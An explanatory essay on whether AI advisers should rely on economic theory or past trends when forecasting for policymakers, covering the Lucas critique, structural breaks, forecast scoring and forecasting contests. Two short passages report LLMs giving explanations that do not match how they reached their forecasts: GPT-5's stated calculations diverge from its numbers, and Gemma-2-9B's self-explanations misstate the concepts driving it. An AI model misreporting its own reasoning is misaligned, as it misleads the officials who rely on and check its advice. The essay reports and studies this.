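# Should AI Systems Rely on Theory or on Trend When Advising Policymakers?

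## The two questions policymakers ask, and how forecasts are scored

Governments use forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment to set taxes, spending and interest rates. Economists derive those forecasts from theories of what causes what, from patterns in past data, or from both. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and answers questions in words, can use either approach, and some central banks have begun to use such models. Expert theory has often forecast no better than very simple rules, so it matters whether an AI adviser relies more on theory or on past patterns, and it also matters what the policymaker has asked.

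Suppose a finance ministry asks its AI adviser what inflation will be next year, and then what a tax cut would do to it. The first question calls for a *baseline forecast*, a prediction of what will happen if policy continues as expected. The second is a *policy-effect question*, about how inflation with the cut would differ from inflation without it. The ministry can check the baseline forecast by waiting a year, but it cannot check the answer to the second question that way, because it will see inflation only with the cut or only without it.

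The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic estimates for Congress, answers both sorts of question and publishes the answers separately. In its January forecast, CBO (2026) put inflation at 2.8 percent for 2025, 2.7 percent for 2026, 2.3 percent for 2027 and 2.1 percent for 2028. Those figures assume current law, and *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (CBO, 2026) describes the baseline as what would happen "if laws governing taxes and spending generally remained unchanged".

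CBO had to answer a policy-effect question about the 2025 reconciliation act, a large package of tax and spending changes that became law in July 2025. In a February working paper on how it estimated the act's economic effects, CBO (2026) reasons that lower taxes and higher spending raise demand, which pushes up prices. Throughout the paper, the symbol Δ means a change from the January 2025 baseline, not from the year before. CBO expects inflation to edge down between 2025 and 2026, and it also estimates that the act raises inflation in the short term. Both can be true because inflation would have fallen further without the act.

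To get from a law to a number, CBO needs a causal chain. In the simplest form of its short-term model, the change in output (ΔY) is the direct change in demand (ΔD) times a multiplier:

$$\Delta Y = \Delta D \times \text{demand multiplier}$$

ΔD depends on who receives the money. CBO assumes that households unable to borrow or save spend all their extra income in the year it arrives, while other households spend two cents for each extra dollar of lifetime income. The multiplier includes the knock-on effects and the US Federal Reserve's reaction, which dampens them. CBO's central estimate is 1.15 over four quarters but only 0.50 over eight, because the effect is negative from the fourth quarter on. A policy that directly adds $10 billion to demand would therefore add $11.5 billion to output in the first year, but a total of only $5 billion over two years. CBO's estimates of the one-year multiplier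 range from 0.38 to 1.90. Past inflation rates alone would not be enough to calculate any of these quantities.

Even a baseline needs an assumption about policy, and forecasters choose different ones. *Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023) compares four large central banks. Staff at the European Central Bank assume the interest rates that financial markets expect. The Bank of England produces one set of forecasts using market expectations and another using constant rates. Members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee each assume the policy they consider appropriate. This makes their inflation forecasts hard to interpret, because a forecast that inflation will return to target is less informative if it assumes whatever policy would achieve that.

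Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference between prediction and causation with rain. A policymaker in a drought who considers paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dances cause rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. They write the decision as *X₀*, the outcome as *Y* and the payoff as *π*, and ask how the payoff changes with the decision:

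$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The term before the plus sign is the decision's direct payoff. It depends on *Y*, so the policymaker has to predict *Y*. The final factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the decision's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. This factor is zero for an umbrella, because umbrellas do not change the weather. A rain dance has no direct payoff, because it is worth something only if it brings rain. A tax cut has both a direct payoff and an effect on the outcome. It leaves people with more money whatever happens to inflation, though the ministry will welcome it less if inflation is already going to be high, and it also changes inflation.

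Kleinberg and colleagues also show why a good predictor can be a bad guide to causes. Suppose a regression estimates the effect of one variable at 1, give or take 0.001, and the effect of another at 4, give or take 10. Because the second estimate is so noisy, a forecaster would do well to shrink it towards zero, accepting some bias in exchange for steadier predictions. But a minister who controls the second variable would be making a serious mistake to conclude from the shrunken estimate that changing it has no effect.

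### From random walks to models of the whole economy

A *trend-based forecast* extends patterns in past data without explaining what causes them. A *theory-based forecast* follows from a stated account of what causes what. Most methods in use fall between the two.

The random walk is at the trend end of the range, and its forecast for next year is this year's value. An ARIMA model uses more of a series' history, combining several past values and past forecast errors. A vector autoregression (VAR) adds other series, so that past interest rates or unemployment can inform the inflation forecast. A VAR with many series has more coefficients than the data can estimate precisely, so a Bayesian VAR pulls them towards a simple pattern. None of these methods requires a theory of why inflation changes.

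Forecasting models use theory to different degrees. Giacomini (2015), in *Economic theory and forecasting*, counts as theory everything from accounting identities, such as the rule that national output is the sum of its components, to complete models of an economy. Semi-structural models, such as FRB/US at the Federal Reserve, use more theory than accounting identities alone. Fully *structural models* use still more, and their equations are meant to describe causal relations that still hold when policy changes. The best-known structural models at central banks are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. They describe the economy period by period (dynamic), include random shocks (stochastic), and require the choices of households, firms and the central bank to fit together in all markets at once (general equilibrium).

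A standard example is the model that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (Chib, Tan and Zhang, 2025) sets it out in 46 equations. In the model, firms can reset their prices only occasionally, wages are also sticky, household spending depends partly on habit, and firms incur a cost when they change their investment quickly. There are seven kinds of shock, including changes in technology, government spending and monetary policy. Economists fit the model to seven observed series: growth in output, consumption, investment and wages, plus hours worked, inflation and the interest rate.

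The distinction between theory and trend is not sharp in practice. Giacomini points out that economists added some of these frictions partly because real data change slowly, and any mechanism that makes a variable persist can improve forecasts, even if its theoretical basis is doubtful. Central banks also use several models side by side and, as Binder and Sekkel describe, combine the results with expert judgement. Chib and colleagues mix theory and data more thoroughly. They used a DSGE model to simulate 10 million quarters of data, then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, on batches that were 90 percent simulated and 10 percent real. Performance got worse overall when they reduced the share of simulated data.

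A general-purpose LLM does not fit either class neatly, since it has absorbed economic theories along with the data. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gives an example in which an LLM is told to forecast US interest rates using no knowledge from after 15 May 2002. The answer cites the pattern that the Federal Reserve had typically raised rates in quarter-point steps since the early 1990s. It also puts the neutral interest rate, a theoretical rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, at roughly 5 percent.

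Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, collected 7,078 short explanations that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote alongside its estimates of US economic figures. In one, the model takes a first-quarter level of 24,066 billion dollars, adds growth of 1.3 percent to reach 24,379 billion, and then trims the result to 24,050 billion because of "mixed signals" in the economy. But the 1.3 percent was an annual rate, so it should have added only about a fourth of that for one quarter, and the supposedly modest trim turns growth into a slight fall. Such adjustments are common. Among 604 explanations with both a checkable calculation and a forecast, the two numbers differed in 69.5 percent, sometimes because the calculation concerned an earlier period.

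An LLM may not accurately report whether it used theory or trend to make a forecast. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) examined Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into labelled concepts. Economic concepts clearly shaped the forecasts. For the 2008 financial crisis, the model had predicted a rise in short-term Treasury rates, but it predicted a fall when the researchers strengthened the concept of quantitative easing (large bond purchases by a central bank). However, the model's own explanations poorly matched the concepts that drove its forecasts. Larger models may explain themselves better, but for now it is safer to judge an LLM's forecasts by their results.

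### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the *root mean square error* (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared forecast error. A lower RMSE is better, but the number means little alone because inflation is easier to predict in a calm decade than in a turbulent one. Forecasters therefore compare it with the RMSE of a *naive benchmark*, a simple rule such as "same as last year" or "the historical average" that any serious method should beat. The method's RMSE divided by the benchmark's is its *relative error*, and a value below 1 means the method is more accurate than the benchmark.

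Suppose that inflation over four years is 2.0, 2.4, 5.0 and 4.0 percent. The benchmark forecast is that inflation will be the same as last year. The alternative is a simple theory that inflation always returns to 2.0 percent, perhaps because that is the central bank's target and people trust it. The errors below are actual inflation minus the forecast.

| Year | Actual inflation | "Same as last year" | Error | "Return to 2.0" | Error |
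|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{naive}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4^2 + 2.6^2 + (-1.0)^2}{3}} = 1.62$$

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{theory}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4^2 + 3.0^2 + 2.0^2}{3}} = 2.09$$

The theory's relative error is 2.09 / 1.62 = 1.29, so its error was 29 percent larger than that of a rule with no economics in it.

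Three observations are very weak evidence, though. Both methods forecast 2.0 in year 2, so the comparison rests on only two years. If inflation had dropped to 2.5 percent in year 4 instead of 4.0, the theory would have been more accurate, with a relative error of 0.85. An ordinary t-test on the yearly differences in squared error gives a value of about 1.9, but a sample this small would need 4.3 to reach significance at the 5 percent level. We also can't tell from these figures whether the jump to 5.0 was a passing shock or a *structural break*, a lasting change in how an economy behaves that makes past patterns misleading.

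How well a model appears to forecast can depend on the benchmark and the period. Giacomini warns that an average over a long sample can make two models look equally accurate when one was better early on and the other later. RMSE also rests on an assumption about which mistakes matter. It counts an error twice as large four times as much, and it treats forecasting too high the same as forecasting too low. In an earlier study of bond yields, Andrea Carriero and Giacomini found that restrictions from finance theory looked no more useful than a random-walk assumption under squared error, but that they helped when the same forecasts were scored by the profit on a bond portfolio.

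Forecasts given as probabilities need another test. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts. Someone who always quotes the long-run frequency of recessions may be well calibrated and still give no warning of the next one.

The quickest way to gather more observations is a *backtest*, which tests a method on past periods whose outcomes are already known. The tester fits the model to data up to some date, forecasts the next period, moves the date forward and repeats. This is a reasonably fair test of a random walk, which uses only the previous value. Hindsight can affect the results for richer models, because economists choose a model's assumptions after seeing much of the history they will test it on. Giacomini raises this concern about the Smets–Wouters model.

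The problem is far worse with LLMs because inflation and output figures are among the most widely reported numbers in the world. A model may remember the answer from its training data, a flaw called *contamination*. Telling the model to pretend that it is 2002 is a weak remedy, since earlier research cited by Zhao and colleagues found that such instructions suppress later knowledge only partially. The answer in *Fake Date Tests* refers to "past work (pre-2002)", a phrase that someone writing in May 2002 would be unlikely to use.

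A *live test* avoids contamination because the tester records each forecast before the outcome exists. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs on *nowcasts*, estimates of a current figure, such as this quarter's output or last month's unemployment, before the official release. They also showed what a leak would look like by letting GPT-5 keep making estimates after the official figure was published. Its estimates of the March 2026 unemployment rate had been between 4.40 and 4.45 percent, and within a day of the release they moved to the official 4.3 percent. But live testing is slow. In about six months, the AI models in the main test produced hundreds of thousands of hourly estimates, but these covered only the months from November 2025 to March 2026, so each monthly series had at most five outcomes to score them against.

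## Formal arguments about when theory is needed and when trend wins

A low relative error shows that a method forecasts well while policy follows its usual course. The method may still fail to predict what a new policy would do, and economists have argued since the 1940s about what else is needed to predict that. Their arguments rely on small models in which the true causes are fixed in advance, so readers can work out where each method fails.

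### Structure and untried policies

In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain why theory is needed. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would give an accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and a driver could use it to hold a given speed. But the relation does not explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation *autonomous* to the extent that it holds despite changes elsewhere in the system, and thought the main task of economic theory was to find such relations.

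Past data may give no hint that a relation is fragile. If an outcome *y* depends on causes *x₁* to *xₙ* through a function *f*, Haavelmo defined the *potential influence* of one cause as the change in *y* when that cause alone changes:

$$\Delta_i y = f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta x_i, \dots, x_n) - f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The *factual influence* of *xᵢ* is the part of the variation in *y* that comes from the actual variation in *xᵢ*. A tax rate that no government has changed for thirty years has no factual influence on data from those years, however large its potential influence. A forecaster can safely leave it out until a government decides to change it.

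The economist Jacob Marschak showed in 1953 how to evaluate an untried policy. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, reviews the argument, which concerns a new tax on a commodity. Suppose buyers demand 90 − 5*P* units at price *P* and sellers supply 4*P*. The market settles at a price of 10 and sales of 40. If it has always settled there, a trend-based forecast of 10 and 40 is perfect.

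Now the government adds a 20 percent tax. Buyers pay 1.2*P* when sellers receive *P*, so the market settles where

$$90 - 5(1.2P) = 4P$$

Sellers now receive 9, buyers pay 10.80 and sales fall to 36. These figures can be calculated from the demand and supply equations, which still hold under the tax even though no past observation includes it. The relation "the price is 10" had little autonomy because it depended on both equations and on the absence of a tax.

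The economist still has to find the two slopes. Past prices and quantities are not enough if both curves move, because a change in price may come from either. It helps to find an outside event that shifts only one curve. Suppose a bad harvest cuts supply by 9 units at every price, and the price rises from 10 to 11 while sales fall from 40 to 35. Since demand has not shifted, the fall of 5 units for a price rise of 1 is the slope of the demand curve. A shift in demand alone would reveal the slope of supply in the same way.

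Economists can sometimes predict a policy's effects without theory. Heckman points out that if a government has used a policy before, and an economist can adjust for other changes since, predicting its effects is little more than looking them up in a table. Todd and Wolpin (2023) similarly note that economists can evaluate an existing programme by comparing people with and without it, or the same people before and after. To evaluate an untried programme, they need some relation that will stay the same once it begins. In a 1947 essay quoted on the economics blog Uneasy Money, Tjalling Koopmans complained of researchers who study economic variables like "the eruptions of a mysterious volcano". He went too far in arguing that no conclusions useful for policy can follow without theory.

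Marschak's method also requires the new policy to be linked to something that has varied before. A tax meets this requirement because it works through the price, and prices have varied in the past. Heckman argues that if a government introduced random taxes into an economy that had never known that sort of uncertainty, no model estimated on past data could predict the result. Haavelmo acknowledged that any set of supposedly basic relations might follow from a more basic set, and that building a good set is partly "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge".

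### When people change their behaviour

In the market example, buyers respond to the price in the same way before and after the tax. Robert Lucas argued that economists often have no right to assume this. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, begins with the standard forecasting model of the time, in which next period's economy *y* depends on its present state, policy *x*, random shocks *ε* and a set of fixed behavioural parameters *θ*:

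$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Economists estimated *θ* from past data, put a different policy into *x* and simulated the result. But *θ* summarises how households and firms make decisions, and sensible decisions depend on what people expect policy to be. If a change in policy changes those expectations, it also changes *θ*. Lucas therefore replaced *θ* with *θ*(*λ*), where *λ* is the rule that policy follows. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

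Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Suppose a machine costs 100, the interest rate is 14 percent and the machine loses 15 percent of its value a year. A firm that buys the machine and uses it for a year pays 114 including interest and is left with a machine worth 85, so the year's use costs 29.

A 10 percent credit cuts the price of a new machine from 100 to 90. If firms expect the credit to be permanent, they save little by buying, because old machines lose value when next year's buyers can also get new ones for 90. Firms gain more if they expect the credit to end after a year, since they can buy at 90 and own a machine when new ones cost 100 again. Lucas considered a credit that lasts one year and then stays off for five years on average. It affects investment even in the years when it is off, because there is a one-in-five chance that it will return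 the next year and reduce the value of machines bought today.

| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use, credit off | Cost of a year's use, credit on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent credit | 29.00 | 26.10 | 2.90 |
| One year on, five years off on average | 30.70 | 17.60 | 13.10 |

In Lucas's model, the extra investment is proportional to the difference, so the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one. In the extreme case of a credit that is always brief but returns almost at once, the ratio is about 7. In their leading estimates of tax credits' effects, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had assumed that firms treated every change as permanent. Lucas concluded that the true stimulus from a temporary credit could be several times larger, though the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms needed more than a year to adjust.

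The critique also applied to the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, producers raise output only when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose they expect 2 percent inflation, and each point above that adds half a percent to output. In a year of 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above normal. An adviser who extrapolates from many such years might recommend keeping inflation at 4 percent permanently. But producers would come to expect 4 percent, and output would return to normal.

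Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record and explained how forecasters maintained it. When a model's recent forecasts had been too high, they lowered its constant term by the average of the recent errors. With this adjustment, the Wharton model, a leading commercial model of the US economy, forecast more accurately than its published equations alone. But the adjustment is also a sign that *θ* was drifting, and forecasters who correct for drift afterwards have not learned how a new policy would change *θ*.

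The critique has limits that Lucas partly acknowledged. Economists can predict how people will respond to a rule they understand, but not to a series of surprises. Lucas therefore wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". Heckman adds that Lucas compared the economy before a change of rule with its eventual state, and did not analyse the path between them. Many policymakers care mainly about that path.

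One response was to repair the existing models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposed simulating policies with the same equations but requiring people's expectations to be consistent with the new policy. It used this technique to test different rates of money growth in a model from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and in the larger FRB-MIT-Penn model. Other economists built new models from assumptions about preferences and technology, which they hoped would still hold when policy changed. DSGE models came from this second approach.

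According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon found that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended for evaluating policy was itself open to the Lucas critique. People who form expectations carefully will also expect governments to change their rules from time to time, so an economist who simulates a change of rule as a complete surprise leaves out some of what people know. Grossman's answer was to model the government's choice of policy as well.

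How much *θ* moves when policy changes is an empirical question. Heckman describes the evidence that policy shifts altered the parameters of large economic models as "at best mixed", although the supply shocks of the 1970s definitely disrupted them. The critique shows that a policy simulation can be badly wrong despite an excellent forecasting record, but not that every policy change will produce a large error. For a small change of a familiar kind, past responses may be a reasonable guide.

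### The thermostat

Extrapolation can also fail when nobody changes their behaviour at all. Let *y* be the gap between inflation and its target, *s* a shock that raises inflation, and *r* the central bank's interest rate measured from its normal level. Suppose that each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by one point:

$$y = s - r$$

The bank observes the shock and sets *r* = *s*, like a thermostat that turns up the heating exactly as much as the weather turns colder. The outcome never moves:

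| Shock *s* | Rate *r* | Outcome *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

Someone who extrapolates from this record will forecast *y* = 0 and be right every time. They will also find no relation between interest rates and inflation, and might advise the bank to stop adjusting rates. If the bank takes that advice and leaves *r* at 0 when the shock is 2, the outcome is 2.

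The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this mistake. *E*(*y* | *r* = 0) is the average outcome when the rate happens to be 0, and *E*(*y* | do(*r* = 0)) is the average outcome if someone sets the rate to 0 regardless of what would normally determine it. In the example, the rate happens to be 0 only when there is no shock, so the first quantity is 0. If someone sets the rate to 0 during a shock of 2, the shock remains and the outcome is 2. To calculate the second quantity, an economist must know that the shock affects both the rate and inflation. That knowledge has to come from theory, an experiment or an understanding of how the bank makes decisions, because the table fits equally well with a world in which neither shocks nor rates affect inflation.

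No central bank is a perfect thermostat, but a good one comes close enough to cause trouble. Rowe (2002), in *How to Improve Inflation Targeting at the Bank of Canada*, considers a bank whose interest rate *R* affects inflation *π* after *k* periods. The bank watches an indicator *X*, and *e* is an error that nobody can predict:

$$\pi_t = A + B R_{t-k} + C X_{t-k} + e_t$$

To hit a constant target *π\**, the bank sets its rate so that expected inflation equals the target. Substituting that choice into the equation removes both *R* and *X*:

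$$\pi_t = \pi^* + e_t$$

An economist who tries to estimate the original equation will find no correlation between inflation and either the earlier interest rate or the indicator. Rowe says the estimated equation should look like "total rubbish" although it is true by assumption. Money growth in the United States may similarly have stopped correlating with inflation. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, reproduces an argument that the Federal Reserve seems to have begun acting like a thermostat around 1985, adjusting the money supply to offset other influences on prices.

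Random mistakes by the bank would help the economist. Suppose that shocks have a variance of 4 and that the bank adds a random error with a variance of 1 to its rate. An economist who can observe the shocks and hold them constant will recover the true effect of −1, but one who compares only rates and inflation will get −0.2, because most of the movement in rates still offsets a shock. Rowe warns that apparent mistakes may not be random. The bank may have been responding to information that the economist lacks.

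Rowe also used the otherwise uninformative data to test how well the bank was responding to its indicators. If the bank makes the best use of an indicator, that indicator should not predict later misses of the target. A remaining correlation therefore shows that the bank has been reacting to it too much or too little. Rowe found that over the previous decade the Bank of Canada had responded about right on average, but had overreacted to some indicators and underreacted to others. A statistical pattern can thus show how to improve an existing rule, provided that the person reading it knows the bank is already adjusting policy to hit its target.

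This differs from the Lucas critique, which concerns relations that break because people adapt to a new policy. In Rowe's example, the relation between interest rates and inflation still holds, and successful policy only hides it. Rowe suggests that some cases of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to collapse once policymakers use it for control, may be illusions of this kind.

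### The costs of using theory to forecast

The early structural models needed many assumptions to separate causes from effects, and Christopher Sims objected in 1980 that these assumptions were "incredible". The commodity example also needs such an assumption, because the bad harvest reveals the slope of demand only if the weather does not affect demand as well. If bad weather also makes people want 4.5 more units at every price, the price rises to 11.50 and sales fall to 37, so the estimated slope is −2 instead of the true −5. An economist who combined this estimate with the correct supply curve would expect the 20 percent tax to reduce sales by 2.5 units, when the true figure is 4.

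Those data would not reveal the mistake. Heckman stresses that when a model has just enough assumptions to produce an answer, no statistical test can check them, because different assumptions fit the same observations equally well. T. C. Liu argued in 1960 that economists left variables out of their equations for convenience, and that a serious reading of theory would include many more. Liu concluded that forecasters should use equations that relate outcomes to past data. Sims proposed VARs, which impose far fewer theoretical restrictions.

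Sims's objection is strong for baseline forecasts, because a forecaster does not need to know why two variables move together if they will continue to do so. It is weaker for policy effects, because a VAR also needs assumptions before anyone can interpret one of its shocks as, say, a change in monetary policy. The objection shows that some theories are not credible, but advising a minister on the effects of a tax still requires causal knowledge.

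Complicated models have another disadvantage, which applies even when every assumption is true. Suppose that a variable really affects the outcome, with a coefficient *β*. Its own variance is 1, the noise has variance *σ²*, and there are *n* past observations. Leaving the variable out adds *β²* to the mean squared error of the forecast. Including it means estimating *β*, and the estimation error adds about *σ²*/*n*. The forecaster does better to leave it out when

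$$\beta^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a noise variance of 1 and 100 observations, omitting a variable whose true coefficient is 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the squared forecast error, while estimating its effect adds about 0.01. Including a variable that theory correctly identifies as relevant can therefore make forecasts worse.

The error added by estimating coefficients grows quickly with the size of the model. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) uses a VAR with seven variables and four past values of each. Each equation has 29 coefficients, including the constant, for a total of 203. Even with fifty years of quarterly data, estimating 29 coefficients freely would add roughly 15 percent to an equation's mean squared error. Bayesian VARs are a way to reduce this added error.

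But theory can also make a model smaller. The Smets–Wouters DSGE model explains the same seven series with 36 estimated parameters, because its equations restrict how the variables can move together. Giacomini notes that restrictions need not be correct to improve forecasts, and that in a large system almost any restriction may help. So if a DSGE model forecasts better than an unrestricted VAR, its economics may be right, or it may simply have fewer parameters to estimate. Comparing it with a VAR simplified without using economic theory helps distinguish the two explanations.

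Haavelmo saw the danger in simplifying too far. Economists often find that a relation with fewer variables fits past data as well as the one their theory suggested, so they drop the other variables. Those variables may be the ones that would have explained a later structural break.

### Structural breaks

In the 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of why forecasts fail. They argued that sudden shifts in a variable's average level cause most of the serious failures, and that a model with the wrong causes may forecast better after such a shift than one with the right causes.

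If a variable fluctuates around a fixed mean *μ* with independent noise of variance 1, the correct model forecasts *μ* every period and has a mean squared error of 1. The rule "same as last period" has a mean squared error of 2, because its error includes the noise from both periods. While the mean stays fixed, the correct model is clearly better, with a root mean squared error √(1/2), or about 0.71, times that of the rule.

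Then the mean jumps by 4 and stays there. The old model's forecasts are now off by 4 plus the noise in every period, so its mean squared error is 4² + 1 = 17. The naive rule also misses the jump, with a mean squared error of 4² + 2 = 18, but in the next period it forecasts from the new level and its mean squared error returns to 2. From then on, the old model's relative error is √(17/2), or 2.92.

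The table also includes the kind of correction Lucas described, in which the forecaster adjusts the old model by the average of its last four errors.

| Method | Calm period | First period after jump | Second | Third | Fourth | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| "Same as last period" | 2 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Old model, corrected by last four errors | 1.25 | 17.25 | 10.25 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

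The corrected model takes longer to recover than the naive rule but has smaller errors in calm times. If the forecaster corrects the model using only the latest error, the model and the naive rule become identical in this example. So a theory-based forecast that recovers from a structural break may do so because of the correction.

Even infrequent breaks can favour the naive rule. The old model's squared error is 1 lower than the naive rule's in each calm period and in the first period after the jump, but 15 higher in each later period. If forecasters take four quarters to replace the old model, its total squared error will be larger than the naive rule's unless at least 44 calm quarters (11 years) came before the jump.

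The advantage is this large only if the jump is permanent. Suppose the variable rises by 4 for one period and then returns to its old mean. The old model has an error of 17 once and then 1 again. The naive rule has an error of 18 in the period of the rise and 18 again in the next, when it projects a shock that has already passed. When inflation jumps, a forecaster has to judge whether the change is permanent or temporary, and knowing the cause may help. For example, a rise in sales tax pushes up prices once, so a theory that distinguishes price levels from inflation rates implies that the increase in inflation will disappear after a year.

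The naive rule also cannot predict a break. If the government announces the policy that will move the mean, and a theory correctly predicts a shift of 4, a forecaster who uses the theory has an error of 1 in the first period, compared with 18 for the naive rule. Giacomini suggests that theory may be most useful to forecasters as a guide to relations that stay stable when others change, which is close to what Haavelmo meant by autonomy. It is hard to know in advance which theory has found these stable relations.

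### Successful policy leaves little to forecast

Theories can be true even if they have often forecast no better than naive rules. One possible explanation is that policy works like a thermostat. When a central bank offsets every influence on inflation that it can foresee, only unforeseeable shocks still move inflation, and even a true theory cannot predict those.

Suppose the shocks to inflation have a predictable part with a variance of 4 and an unpredictable part with a variance of 1. If the bank does nothing, someone who always forecasts the average has a mean squared error of 5, while someone with the correct theory can reduce this to 1. The theory's relative error is √(1/5), or 0.45. If the bank offsets the predictable part, both forecasters have a mean squared error of 1. The relative error rises to 1, although the theory is still correct and the bank may be using it to set interest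 rates.

Edge and Gürkaynak make this argument about the Great Moderation, the period of unusually stable growth and inflation that began in the mid-1980s. They found that DSGE, statistical and judgemental forecasts were all poor in absolute terms. DSGE models often imply that inflation should be hard to forecast when monetary policy is strong, but a wrong model would also fail when there is little to forecast, so the poor forecasts are not evidence for or against them. They conclude that forecasting ability in this period is a bad way to judge models, and that a model that forecast poorly may still give reasonable answers about what a different policy would have done.

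The argument can excuse only some forecasting failures. A correct theory with accurately estimated parameters should forecast at least as well as the historical average. If its relative error is well above 1 over many periods, the cause must be something other than successful policy, such as poor estimates, a structural break or a mistaken theory. The argument also applies only to variables that policymakers try to stabilise, and only to forecasts far enough ahead for their decisions to take effect. Economists who defend a theory this way should be able to point to another test it has passed, such as predicting the effects of policies that governments introduced for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy.

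### Decisions that need only a prediction

In some policy decisions, the effect of the action is known, but whether it is worthwhile depends on something uncertain. Kleinberg and colleagues call these prediction policy problems and compare them to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Their main example is hip and knee replacement. Surgery costs about $15,000 and requires months of painful recovery. Patients' lives improve only afterwards, so surgery is worthwhile only for those who live long enough to benefit. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, would therefore gain from knowing which patients are likely to die soon of other causes.

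Kleinberg and colleagues studied the records of 98,090 Medicare patients who had a joint replacement in 2010. They predicted deaths without a theory of why patients die, by fitting a model with 3,305 variables to about two-thirds of the records and testing it on the rest. Overall, 4.2 percent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1 percent with the highest predicted risk, the share was 43.5 percent according to the paper's results table and 56 percent according to its text. The researchers estimated that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people likely to benefit.

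Some causal questions remained. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. They also had to consider whether the patients at highest risk of dying gained the most from new joints, which they checked indirectly using physical therapy and earlier doctor visits for joint pain. If those patients did gain more, even a perfect prediction of mortality could lead to the wrong decision.

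Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on prediction algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and in each case found large benefits at no net cost to the government. They recommend more research and careful evaluation, and don't treat the figures as a reason to expand every programme. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also found large potential gains in their study of bail decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. But they stressed that an algorithm's value depends on its link to a decision, on what the decision-maker wants to achieve and on an unbiased estimate of what would have happened otherwise. That estimate is hard to get for bail, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

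People may also respond to the predictions. If a health inspectorate uses past violations to choose which restaurants to visit, owners can learn what triggers an inspection and change that instead of cleaning their kitchens. The old pattern then stops predicting which kitchens are dirty, for the reason Lucas gave.

Some economic decisions resemble the umbrella decision. A ministry that sets aside money for next year's unemployment benefits mainly needs an accurate forecast of the number of claimants, because setting the money aside will hardly change that number. An interest-rate decision, like the tax cut, also requires a causal estimate.

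## Contests between economic models and naive forecasts

The formal arguments show when theory or trend should forecast better, but not how often those conditions have held. Economists have tried to find out by running contests in which several methods forecast the same past periods and the one with the smallest errors wins. Most are backtests, in which researchers generate the forecasts after the fact. A few use forecasts that institutions published at the time, which removes the advantage of hindsight.

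### Early defeats for large models

In 1972 Charles Nelson tested the FRB-MIT-Penn model, a large structural model of the US economy, against ARIMA equations that predicted each variable only from its own history. The ARIMA equations had smaller errors for most variables in the quarters after those used to estimate the model.

In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff used the leading structural models of exchange rates to forecast the dollar against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound, one to twelve months ahead. The models could not beat a random walk, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual future values of the other variables they needed, such as interest rates and money supplies. Ca' Zorzi, Kolasa and Rubaszek (2016) report in *Exchange rate forecasting with DSGE models* that many later studies confirmed the result.

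In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian reported a similar result for forecasts of US inflation a year ahead from 1984 to 1999. As Edge and Gürkaynak recount, a random walk was more accurate than models based on the Phillips curve and than the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepare for each meeting on interest rates.

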